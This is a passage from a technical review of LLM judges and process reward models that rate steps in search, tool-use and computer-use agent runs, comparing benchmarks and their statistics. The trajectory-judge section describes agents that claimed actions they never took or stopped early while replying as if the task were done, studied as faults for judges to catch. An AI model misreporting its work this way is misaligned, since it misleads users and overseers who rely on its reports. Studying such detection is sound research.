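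The mix of steps may also have helped ReasonRAG. Only 25% of its labelled actions are queries, while 32% extract evidence and 43% are answers. An answer ends the trajectory, so its value depends only on its F1 score and the number of steps taken, without the noise from continuations that makes rollouts unreliable for queries. An answer can still score well because the model recalled it from memory, even if the search didn't help.

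### ProRAG's combination of tree search and a judge

*ProRAG* also uses a tree search and calls its critic a process reward model based on Monte Carlo tree search, but GPT-4o labels the candidate steps that the search generates. The researchers ran 200 simulations on each of 728 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another multi-hop set. They then asked GPT-4o which of two alternative steps from the same point in a tree was logically sounder. They trained a critic on the resulting 8,255 pairs, using the same pairwise loss as RAG-Gym.

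The tree search in *ProRAG* had already given every step a value based on rollouts, but the researchers did not use those values as labels. They considered the values "primarily outcome-oriented", since a step that makes an unsupported assumption scores well if it leads to the right answer. Xiong and colleagues make a similar argument about false positives. *ProRAG* does not report results for a critic trained on the tree's own values, so it does not support this argument with a direct comparison.

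The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgement on 50 random pairs and found 96% agreement. With only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 99%. This figure measures GPT-4o itself, while the 85.85% in RAG-Gym measures a critic that learned from its judge. The task also differed from RAG-Gym's, because GPT-4o had to say which step was logically valid, and a logical query can still find nothing useful. The two percentages therefore do not show that GPT-4o judges general questions better than medical ones, or that RAG-Gym's critic lost accuracy in learning from its judge.

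Adding the critic's step scores to the reward raised the actor's average F1 over five sets from 42.6, with reinforcement learning on final answers alone, to 47.0. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned model. The full method, which first fine-tunes the actor on steps that the critic approves, reached 49.2. With that fine-tuning but without the critic's scores in the reward, reinforcement learning reached 46.7, so the step scores added 2.5 points.

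Of the three studies, only RAG-Gym compares a judge's labels with rollout labels while keeping the rest of the agent the same. *ProRAG* lists ReasonRAG, which uses rollout labels, at 42.3, almost 7 points below its own agent, which uses a judge's labels. But ProRAG also adds reinforcement learning with fresh attempts, which ReasonRAG lacks, and the two may use different base models. *ProRAG* lists Qwen3-8B as the base model for its own agent and every rival, yet its F1 scores for ReasonRAG match those in *Process vs. Outcome Reward* on all five sets, and those came from the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the scores were copied, part of the gap comes from the newer model.

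## Can a judge rate the steps of long searches on the open web?

Most of the questions discussed so far take only a few lookups, often in Wikipedia. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI, asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. One question describes an artist whose father was a Protestant minister. The artist was briefly married to a colloquial poet who had studied engineering, later married a fashion designer, and in the 1980s founded a school for their art in a village where that art had not existed before. The answer is Evelyne Porret, who founded a pottery school in the Egyptian village of Tunis.

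A judge has less information for rating a step in a long search on the open web than for rating one on a two-hop Wikipedia question. The makers of a two-hop question know which pages hold the answer, so a good query is one that finds those pages. Nobody has marked a correct first query for the Porret question, and an agent could reasonably start with the poet, the school or the father.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SRR-Judge* that small changes in wording can also change the results abruptly. In their run on this question, the query "artist Protestant minister father married fashion designer established art school 1980s village" found nothing useful. Three steps later, "pottery school founded 1980s village" found Porret at once. The word "pottery" does not appear in the question, so a judge rating the query before seeing the results could not have determined that it would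 work.

The searches are also long. In *CRISP*, Mo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight agents on BrowseComp with a limit of 60 turns. The agents' average number of turns ranged from 30 to 39, and their accuracy ranged from 14% to 36%. Even in the correct runs of an agent that Mo and colleagues trained, their labelling model labelled only 34% of the steps as contributing evidence for the answer.

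### How SRR-Judge learned to rate steps

SRR-Judge is a version of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, tuned to rate search steps. Its labels come from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model. Zhang and colleagues ran four actors (DeepSeek-V3.1 itself, Qwen3-235B-A22B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-8B) on 6,050 questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 then read each step with the history before it and gave it a single rating from 1 to 5, using four criteria:

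- **Clarity and conciseness:** whether the reasoning is easy to follow and free of repetition.
- **Logical structure:** whether the step fits the history and brings the answer closer.
- **Query appropriateness:** whether the query matches what the agent is trying to find and uses suitable keywords. If the step is a final answer, the judge decides whether it is correct and faithful to the retrieved documents.
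- **Coverage and room for improvement:** whether the step addresses the main parts of the question and could be better.

These criteria cover the actor's writing as well as its searching, so a clearly explained but useless query can still get a middling rating. DeepSeek-V3.1 also explained each rating and wrote an improved version of the step.

DeepSeek-V3.1 rated every step five times, and Zhang and colleagues kept the majority rating to reduce random variation. They then dropped trajectories whose average rating conflicted with the outcome, such as a highly rated one that ended in a wrong answer. Their threshold was a correlation of 0.7 between ratings and outcomes.

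DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the lowest rating, 1, to only nine steps, so the researchers made 10,000 more examples by attaching a step from an unrelated search to each history. SRR-Judge was therefore trained to recognize a 1 almost entirely from steps that belonged to a different question, which are much easier to spot than the bad queries an actor really writes.

### What the correlation measures

Zhang and colleagues had no correct step ratings to compare theirs with, so they measured how well their ratings predicted the final answer. They used 3,736 new trajectories from the same four actors on four web-search benchmarks. These trajectories averaged 6.12 searches, far fewer than the 30 or more turns in Mo and colleagues' trajectories.

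Their measure, the point-biserial correlation, is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the two variables has only two values, here right and wrong:

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average rating of trajectories with a right answer, M₀ is the average rating of those with a wrong answer, s is the standard deviation of all the ratings, and p is the share of right answers. If p is 0.3, M₁ is 4.0, M₀ is 3.5, and s is 0.5, then r is 0.46.

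SRR-Judge's average rating of the steps in a trajectory correlated at 0.479 with whether the answer was right. If the average ratings of right and wrong trajectories follow bell curves of equal width, a right trajectory would be rated higher than a wrong one in roughly 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The rating of the last step alone had a slightly higher correlation, 0.495. Both correlations were higher than those of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model that supplied the labels.

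First-step ratings were much less informative for every judge tested, partly because the judge has no search results yet. But the last step is also usually the answer, and the prompt tells the judge to decide whether the answer is correct. The 0.495 therefore mostly measures answer grading, which is a different task from rating queries.

No judge's scores reached a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. Zhang and colleagues explain that the final answer also depends on what the search engine returns, on chance in the actor's exploration, and on other things outside the judge's control. The correlation can therefore be quite low even for a judge that knows each run's chance of success. If half of all runs had a 50% chance and the other half had a 10% chance, such a judge's correlation with the outcome would be only 0.44.

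### Does this make the ratings reliable?

The filter makes the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 hard to interpret. SRR-Judge was trained only on trajectories whose ratings mostly agreed with the outcome, and the test also measured agreement with the outcome. The judge may therefore have become better at predicting success without becoming better at telling a good query from a bad one.

Pooling the four actors could also inflate the correlation. Suppose two actors supply equally many trajectories. The stronger actor is right 50% of the time and writes tidy reasoning that earns an average rating of 4, while the weaker is right 10% of the time and averages 3. Within each actor, the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated to whether the answer is right. The pooled correlation is still 0.31, because the stronger actor gets higher ratings. Pooling benchmarks has the same effect,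 since QwQ-32B answers 46.0% of one benchmark's questions correctly and 5.4% of BrowseComp's. Separate correlations for each actor on each benchmark would show how much of the 0.479 remains.

Sang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAtlas*, compared right and wrong runs by the same agent, though they scored whole searches instead of steps. They turned each search into a graph that shows which earlier results each query and the answer relied on. The score is higher when the evidence leads to the answer, the queries behind the answer cover the question's requirements, and little of the answer comes from memory. Within a single agent, a right run outscored a wrong one about 85% of the time. Some of what makes a search succeed is therefore visible in the search itself, even when the agent is the same.

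The graphs also show why rating steps one at a time is hard. On BrowseComp, the number of the question's requirements that appeared in any query predicted success no better than chance. A count of only the requirements on the main path to the answer ranked a right run above a wrong one 76% of the time. Whether a query ends up on that path depends partly on later steps, which a judge rating it at the time cannot see.

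Sang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, the complete trajectories of 1,350 runs and asked it to predict whether each run's answer was right. It was correct on 73.8% of them, while always predicting "wrong" would have scored about 58%. Their figures imply that it rejected about 93% of the wrong runs but accepted only 47.5% of the right ones. The graph score was correct 77.6% of the time, although some of this lead may come from a better-calibrated cut-off.

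Even if a judge's ratings perfectly predicted whether the answer was right, the steps might still be bad. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to find a racing driver's age at his first race. It uses up its 20 searches without identifying the driver, then guesses 17, which is correct. SRR-Judge gave the agent's last search a 4. In the correlation, this counts as a success for the judge, although the search had failed.

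Search quality can even fall as accuracy rises. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaPRL*, trained agents that answer questions by zooming in on parts of an image. On a hard test set, training on final answers alone raised accuracy by 28.6% but lowered the judged quality of the searches behind correct answers by 8.4%. For their training method, Chen and colleagues recorded how people searched 1,104 of the images and gave the judge those records as a reference. SRR-Judge has neither a human reference like this nor a comparison with experts like the one in RAG-Gym.

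Mo and colleagues tested step labels more directly, by removing steps and letting the agent continue. Their labelling model works backwards from the final answer and marks a step as critical if the step supplied, or led to, evidence that later critical steps do not already cover. A smaller model learns to reproduce these labels. The researchers took 100 runs on difficult exam-style questions, deleted the final answers, and had the agent finish each run with only part of its history.

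| History kept | Accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 35% | 11.09 |
| Critical steps only | 33% | 8.14 |
| Redundant steps only | 27% | 11.67 |

The results go in the right direction, but with 100 questions a 6-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The labelling model is also given the outcome of the search, so its labels can be used for training but cannot help an agent choose its next query.

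### Rating and rewriting

Zhang and colleagues also used SRR-Judge to guide agents as they searched. The judge rates each proposed step and replaces any rated below 4 with its own rewritten version. The table gives pass@1 without and with the judge. Pass@1 is the percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and Xbench-DeepSearch is a set of 100 search questions.

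| Actor | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 5.4 → 9.1 | 23.4 → 29.2 | 46.0 → 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.3 → 14.6 | 36.5 → 37.8 | 53.7 → 55.3 |
| QwQ-32B tuned on DeepSeek-V3.1's searches | 12.6 → 14.4 | 31.8 → 32.0 | 52.7 → 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.7 → 17.0 | 50.5 → 44.5 | 67.7 → 62.0 |

The untuned QwQ-32B gained substantially, but this is weak evidence that the ratings are useful. In these runs the actor proposed only one step at a time, so the judge's rating only determined whether its rewrite was used. SRR-Judge had learned to rewrite from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much better searcher than QwQ-32B. Simply tuning QwQ-32B on DeepSeek-V3.1's correct searches helped about as much on average, and more on BrowseComp. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was the actor, the rewrites made it worse on all three benchmarks. A run in which the judge chose among several proposals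 without rewriting any would isolate the value of the ratings.

The rewrites are not always good advice either. At the first step of the Porret search, SRR-Judge's explanation recommended focusing on the art school, but its rewritten query was about the poet. The agent used eight of its first nine searches on the poet before the judge redirected it to the school.

The workflow can also produce training data. The actor proposes five candidate steps at a time, the judge picks the best and rewrites it if necessary, and the actor trains on the runs that end in a correct answer. After one round, the actor averaged 37.1% over the three benchmarks, against 34.4% for an actor trained on correct runs collected without the judge. The actor trained with the judge scored higher on all three, but each lead was about as large as the variation between repeated runs. A second round raised the average to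 38.6%.

### Judging by written principles

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained a critic that scores each step against written principles. The main principles cover whether the agent takes the right information from the documents, writes a suitable query, and makes the right decision about whether to search. The critic picks the principles that apply, gives points for each, and divides the total by the maximum possible, so a step with 4 points out of 6 scores 0.67. Unlike SRR-Judge, the critic sees a query's results before scoring the query.

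Xu and colleagues built NVProcessBench (NV stands for "non-verifiable") to test critics on searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with at most three turns, which is an easier setting than the open web. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B-A22B used the principles to score the steps of 48,000 trajectories. The researchers discarded the roughly 15% of cases where the two models' scores differed by more than 0.4, reviewed smaller disagreements by hand, and labelled a step good if it scored above the overall mean of 0.652. They then chose 2,000 trajectories for experts to review.

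The selection of steps in NVProcessBench fixes a problem with SRR-Judge's test. Good and bad steps are nearly equal in number, both in searches that reached the right answer and in searches that didn't, so a critic that knew only whether the final answer was right would score about 52%.

| Model | Accuracy on NVProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' critic (a tuned Qwen3-8B) | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 59.0% |
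| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 55.9% |
| ThinkPRM | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 11.6% |

The best result is only about 10 points above guessing, and its lead over the untuned model is small enough to be chance. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which helped to label the benchmark, scored lowest, but its score doesn't really measure judgement because it often answered the question instead of rating the step. The human check is also limited, because people corrected labels that models had proposed, and Xu and colleagues report no figure for how often independent human labels would agree with the corrected ones.

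In one of the paper's examples, the critic catches one mistake and misses another. An agent has to say whether King Diamond or Bob Marley is from Europe. It sends the literal word "query" to the search engine, gets pages about Quaker practice, and answers correctly from memory. The critic gives the search 1 point out of 6, but accepts the agent's statement that King Diamond, who is Danish, was born in Germany.

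The critic still helped in training. A 3-billion-parameter actor trained with its scores averaged 37.5% exact match on seven question sets, compared with 32.9% when the untuned Qwen3-8B was the judge and 32.7% for Search-R1, which trains on final answers alone. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the critic's output format. The critic almost always returned a valid score, while the untuned models did so only 70% to 90% of the time, and missing scores can make training collapse.

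### Reusable rubrics

In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the principles change during training. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that rewards an attempt for beating the average of a group of attempts at the same question. In 41% to 48% of groups, all the attempts tied and so provided no training signal.

ARBOR breaks these ties with rubrics, which are written descriptions of what better and worse searches do:

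1. Qwen-Plus, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, compares the best attempt at a question with weaker ones and drafts rubrics about the search process.
2. A draft survives if its scores differ enough between attempts and do not correlate negatively with the F1 of the answers.
3. After eight drafts have survived, Qwen-Plus merges recurring ideas into general rubrics that apply to any question. The pool holds at most six.
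4. At each training step, Qwen-Plus compares pairs of attempts under two of these rubrics, and the results make a small addition to the reward.
5. ARBOR drops a rubric that stops distinguishing between attempts or begins to correlate negatively with answer scores.

The agents used live Google Search, but the questions came from familiar multi-hop sets such as HotpotQA. ARBOR also scores whole trajectories, so it does not identify which steps were good.

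| Actor | GRPO | Rubrics used once | ARBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 58.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9% | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.8% | 60.1% | 62.8% |

These are average accuracies over four test sets, with Qwen-Plus grading the answers. The gains over GRPO were nearly the same when DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another developer, graded them. Gains in exact match were smaller, at 1.5 to 2.0 points. Reusing rubrics added 1.0 to 2.7 points over discarding them after one question, though the test sets have only 725 questions in total.

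ARBOR removed 32% to 42% of the ties, which Liu and colleagues present as evidence that the rubrics supply information that final answers lack. But random scores would also break ties. The largest reduction was in groups where every attempt was wrong, so the final answers can't show whether the rubrics gave the better search a higher score. The filters can't show this either, because they compare rubric scores with answer scores, not human judgements. The higher accuracy after training is better evidence that the rubrics are useful overall.

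One advantage of the rubrics is that people can read them. The one ARBOR used most is that the agent should identify the person or thing by its standard name and then search for a specific attribute. The second most used is that the agent should stop once it has enough evidence. Both resemble the general habits that RAG-Gym's critic may have learned from a few hundred examples.

### Crediting steps without a judge

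In a different paper also called *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) object to using a separate model to rate steps, because it adds computation and makes training depend on that model's quality and calibration. They also point out that earlier studies, including that of Xu and colleagues, tested their step ratings mostly on questions with short searches.

Their alternative is step-level self-distilled policy optimization (SSPO). DeepSeek-V3.2 first searches the web for evidence that supports each training question's known answer and finds about five short pieces per question. When the actor gets a question wrong, a copy of it receives this evidence and the wrong answer. SSPO then computes how likely the copy is to take each of the original steps. If the extra information makes a step twice as likely, SSPO halves that step's penalty. If it makes the step less likely,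 the penalty grows by up to 20%. Correct runs keep their ordinary GRPO reward.

The copy would be a poor example to imitate. In a test on 50 questions, giving the actor the evidence raised its accuracy from 46% to 82% but cut its average search from 17.7 turns to 3.5. An actor that imitated this behaviour would learn to stop early without having the evidence. When Wu and colleagues tried direct imitation, accuracy on a subset of BrowseComp was 11.8%, compared with 12.8% for GRPO. SSPO reached 14.5% after the same amount of training.

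| Training of the 8B actor | BrowseComp | GAIA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.7% | 44.8% | 67.2% |
| GRPO | 13.6% | 47.3% | 69.8% |
| SSPO | 15.7% | 49.3% | 73.0% |

GAIA and FRAMES are two other benchmarks for agents that look up information. SSPO added only about 5% to the computing time, and 100 training steps with it gave better results than 200 with GRPO. It also penalised broad bundles of queries more than focused queries about one fact, much like the preference in ARBOR's most-used rubric.

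These results show that crediting individual steps can help on long web searches even when no model rates the steps. They don't show that SSPO is better than a good judge, because Wu and colleagues did not train the same actor with a judge's ratings. SSPO also relies on a stronger model to find evidence, though not to rate steps. Because that evidence comes from known answers, SSPO can only train an actor. An agent facing a new question would still need a judge or critic to choose between its proposed queries.

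## What mistakes do judges make on individual steps?

Zhang and colleagues could check SRR-Judge only against final answers. Other researchers have built tests in which every step has a known or human label, so they can count a judge's mistakes directly. Judges in these tests usually err by accepting bad steps, although one small judge rejected nearly everything. The best judges agree with human labels on 77% to 80% of search steps, but on long research runs even strong models miss at least about two thirds of the errors.

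### Finding the first wrong step in mathematics

ProcessBench consists of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to Olympiad questions. Twelve models wrote the solutions, and human experts marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. A judge has to identify the first wrong step or say that the whole solution is correct.

The F1 score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of how often the judge identifies the faulty step in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a correct solution. A judge that identifies the faulty step in 50% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 64%. A judge that accepts every solution scores zero, which is not the case with the F1 based on precision and recall. In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 61.9% and the paper's best critic, a tuned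 14-billion-parameter model, scored 67.5%.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, used open-weight reasoning models as judges, without training them for the task, on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Changing a few words of the prompt changed F1 by up to 3 or 4 points. Many outputs contained no usable verdict. Some judges solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others rechecked the same steps or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. For one 14-billion-parameter judge, accurate checks usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones were concentrated between 7,000 and 8,000.

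Light tuning fixed most of this. The researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model check solutions from Lightman and colleagues' dataset. They kept 1,000 checks that agreed with the human label on every step, had the right format and were not too long. Tuning on these raised the F1 of every judge. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points, so it must have started below 30. Much of its gain probably came from giving usable verdicts at all. The tuned 14-billion-parameter judge also beat a critic that was trained from the same model on 712,000 human step labels.

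This tuning may not help with search. ThinkPRM, the judge it produced, did much worse than guessing in Xu and colleagues' test of search steps, perhaps because it failed to give usable verdicts on an unfamiliar task.

Newer models are now tested on harder benchmarks. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses Hard2Verify, which requires a judge to label every step, and reports a balanced F1 that gives weight to both good and bad steps. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, about ten points more than Claude Opus 4.6 (73.7). GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, scored 69.4, slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro (69.5) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (71.2). Each score is based on only about 200 solutions, so the order below GPT-5.4 is uncertain. The scores can't be compared with those on ProcessBench, but they show that strong models from early 2026 still differed widely at checking mathematics.

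### Choosing between two tool calls

A tool-using agent acts by calling programs, such as a calendar or a file system. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected 984 decisions from four existing tests of such agents. For each decision, the judge sees the history, the available tools and two actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong. It has to pick the correct one, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

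| Judge or critic | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, tuned for this task | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.1% | 35.2% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.3% | 70.1% | 43.2% | 36.0% | 53.6% |
| Math-Shepherd's critic | 59.3% | 33.6% | 53.0% | 57.7% | 50.9% |
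| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |

The full comparison includes eleven open general-purpose models and critics for mathematics or web browsing, and ten of them averaged below 55%. The tuned Qwen3-4B has the highest average only because of BFCL, a test that also supplied some of its training data. On the other three tests it averages 76%, compared with about 85% for GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

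Most judges do worse than guessing on BFCL, meaning they tend to prefer the action labelled wrong. In one example, a user asks the agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The wrong action copies them directly, as the user asked. But the copy tool works only within the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. A judge that checks the action against the user's request, but not against the tool's rules, picks the wrong action.

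Some of the apparent mistakes may also come from wrong labels. For BFCL, a language model found the first mistake in each failed run and wrote a correction. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemini model then judged whether the correction was better than the original action, and the researchers kept the samples on which all three agreed that it was. GPT-5 should get those samples right, yet it scored 44.1% on BFCL. Disputed samples may make up much of the set, or GPT-5 may answer differently when confirming a correction than when choosing between two actions. When the researchers checked 100 samples from all four tests, the labels agreed with human judgement on 96% of them.

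The failure on BFCL probably matters little for search. Search engines accept almost any query, so a judge rarely needs to know hidden rules about what the tool allows.

### Human labels on search steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on real searches. In half of its 1,000 trajectories, an agent answers a question from HotpotQA or GAIA, and the rest use other tools. People labelled all 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1). Making a query that leads to the earl's father would be helpful, following a sensible link that returns an error page would be neutral, and making a claim that no document supports would be harmful. After a harmful step, every later step that depends on it is also labelled harmful until the agent corrects the mistake.

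| Judge | HotpotQA steps | GAIA steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 75.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 72.3% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 70.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 70.0% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.6% | 26.8% |
| Same label for every step | about 53% | about 52% |

The last row is a baseline estimated from the share of each label in the data. Small judges do no better than this baseline on GAIA, where the searches are longer and harder. The best judge comes fairly close to the level of agreement between two human annotators, who agreed on 89.1% of all steps. Those annotators could see labels from three models, but a separate group who couldn't see the models' labels agreed with the final labels 84% of the time.

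Llama-3.1-8B did worse here than a judge that always gives the most common label. RAG-Gym still trained a useful critic on Llama's rankings, perhaps because a weak judge can pick the better of two queries without being able to classify either as good or bad.

Fan and colleagues looked more closely at the mistakes of two judges and found that both gave too many steps a +1. Neutral steps were the hardest to recognise, and the judges often mistook them for helpful ones. The researchers think this happens because the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only from later steps.

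The errors are harder to find in longer runs. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs of agents that search the web, read sources and combine what they find. They divided each run into spans, each a stretch of work on one objective. With help from language models, human experts marked the spans in which the agent relied on a mistaken or unsupported claim that affected its answer. They found such errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct answer.

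The TELBench benchmark has 1,000 runs, each with at least one error and about 12 spans. GPT-5.4 found 34% of the error spans in the easier runs and 23% in the harder ones, and identified the first error in only 15% of runs. Its overall F1, calculated here from precision and recall, was 33.9, compared with 31.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 21.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These scores are much lower than Fan and colleagues' partly because the F1 gives no credit for correctly marking a step as normal. The errors also differ in kind. TELBench doesn't count an unsuccessful search as an error, and the error rate was low in spans spent on retrieval but much higher in spans where the agent made decisions or wrote its answer. The benchmark therefore measures whether judges notice bad conclusions from a search, and provides little evidence about whether they can choose a good query.

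### Progress towards a subgoal

In computer use, as in search, a sensible step can still achieve nothing. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. For every step in an agent's run, human annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. Three sizes of GPT-5.6 served as judges, and each assigned the same labels after receiving the whole run at once.

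The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" labels and the F1 for "no" labels, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer. For example, 15.3% of the human feasibility labels are "no", so a judge that called everything feasible would score only about 46.

| Judge | Subgoal identified | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.4 |
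| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 75.7 |

At maximum reasoning effort, all three models nearly matched people at recognising what the agent was trying to do and whether it had finished, but they were much worse at recognising progress. Of these labels, progress is the closest to what a search judge must decide about a query.

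Raising Sol's reasoning from none to the maximum increased its completion score from 67.8 to 94.3 but lowered its feasibility score from 67.5 to 61.9. The share of labels it marked infeasible fell from 9.7% to 5.1%, further from the human rate. A search judge with the same tendency would keep approving queries about a fact that no page contains.

The prompt can also change how strict a judge is. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges on CUARewardBench, which labels important actions in computer-use runs as good or bad. With one prompt, GPT-5 accepted 92.3% of the good actions and rejected 61.6% of the bad ones. With another, it accepted 64.8% and rejected 86.0%. Its overall accuracy fell only from 77.7% to 74.9%.

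### Four sources of error

Many of the errors in these tests come from four sources. The examples below are invented mistakes in the search for the paternal grandmother of the 7th Earl of Eglinton.

| Source | Example in a search | Tasks that provide the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on an answer | The judge decides that the answer is Margaret Montgomerie and approves every step of a run that names her | Mathematics |
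| Accepting claims without evidence | The agent writes that a page named the earl's father, and the judge doesn't check the page | Customer support, web research |
| Preferring a position or greater length | The judge prefers the query it reads first, or the wordier one | Written answers |
| Losing track of a long run | The judge overlooks a page that named the father and approves another search for him | Web research, computer and phone use |

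### Relying on an answer

A judge that solves the problem itself may approve steps because they lead to its own answer. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave a judge the reference answer. The judge accepted flawed steps in solutions with the right answer and rejected sound steps in solutions with the wrong one. A critic trained on this judge's labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, slightly below the 67.5 scored by a critic trained on labels made without reference answers.

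Repeated checking produced better labels. A 32-billion-parameter judge checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. The researchers then labelled 788 steps without seeing the judge's verdicts. The majority labels matched theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

Relying on an answer could be a bigger problem in search than in mathematics, where the measurements were made, because a judge may remember the answer without working it out. Repeated checking would not help a judge that remembers the same answer every time.

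### Accepting claims without evidence

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) avoids human labels by creating the mistakes, so the location of every fault and the correct verdict on every run are known. A script handles imaginary refund requests without errors, and a program then changes one step, for example by issuing a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

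Each faulty run has a clean version. The paired difference is the share of faulty runs the judge flags minus the share of clean versions it flags. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that cannot tell the versions apart scores 0.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, sees only the request and reply | 61.3% | 33% | 0.16 |
| 14B model, checks every step | 85.7% | 0% | 0.83 |
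| 14B model, majority of three checks | 84.3% | 1% | 0.81 |
| 8B model, checks every step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |

The 8B model flags almost every fault, but it is useless because it also flags every clean run. The reply-only judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the four faults that don't change the reply. Because it is given only the reply, it could not have detected these faults and would have flagged the same replies without them.

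The prompt has to show the judge the steps and also tell it to check them. When the 14B model saw every step but was asked to judge only the reply, its paired difference on those four faults was 0.69. When it was asked to check each step, the difference was 1.00.

The same step-checking judge still accepted claims that nothing in the run supported. In one type of fault, the agent adds one of four invented sentences to its reply, such as a claim that it cancelled a subscription mentioned nowhere else. The judge flagged only 9 of 50 such cases. It caught all 8 that used an apology with a voucher, but only 1 of the 42 that used the other three sentences. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it anyway.

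Taking a majority vote of three checks did not help, because the checks often made the same mistake. Of the 42 invented promises that the majority accepted, 32 had passed all three checks. Rahman and colleagues gained 13 points from voting on mathematics, where more of the mistakes apparently varied from one check to the next. They also used sixteen votes, which average out more random error than three.

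Artificial faults may be easier to catch than real ones. Mohammadi also had a model handle 60 requests. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs in which the rule checker found faults. In the other 7, the agent had stopped early but replied as if it had dealt with the request.

For search, Wang, Feng and colleagues built a remedy called DRIFT. One model reads the whole run and lists the claims the agent relies on, noting where each first appears and which later spans use it. Another checks whether the documents support each claim directly, weakly or not at all, or contradict it. A final pass marks the spans where an unsupported claim affected the answer. Treating Helenor Hay as the earl's grandmother would be an error if no page supported it, but searching for her name would not, because the agent would only be exploring a possibility.

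DRIFT raised GPT-5.4's F1 on TELBench from 33.9 to 52.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 21.9 to 54.9. Most of the gain came from listing the claims. Wrapping the same models in general-purpose coding agents helped much less and sometimes hurt, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. Finding the first error remained difficult, with GPT-5.4's accuracy rising only from 14.9% to 20.8%. These results come from real searches, but DRIFT works on completed runs, so an agent choosing its next query would need a version that works with only the history so far.

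### Position and length

In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) took ten good written answers in each of four languages and damaged each in ten ways, for example by removing sentences or changing numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then had to choose between the original and the damaged version, once in each order. In English it chose the original 81.5% of the time but gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of pairs.

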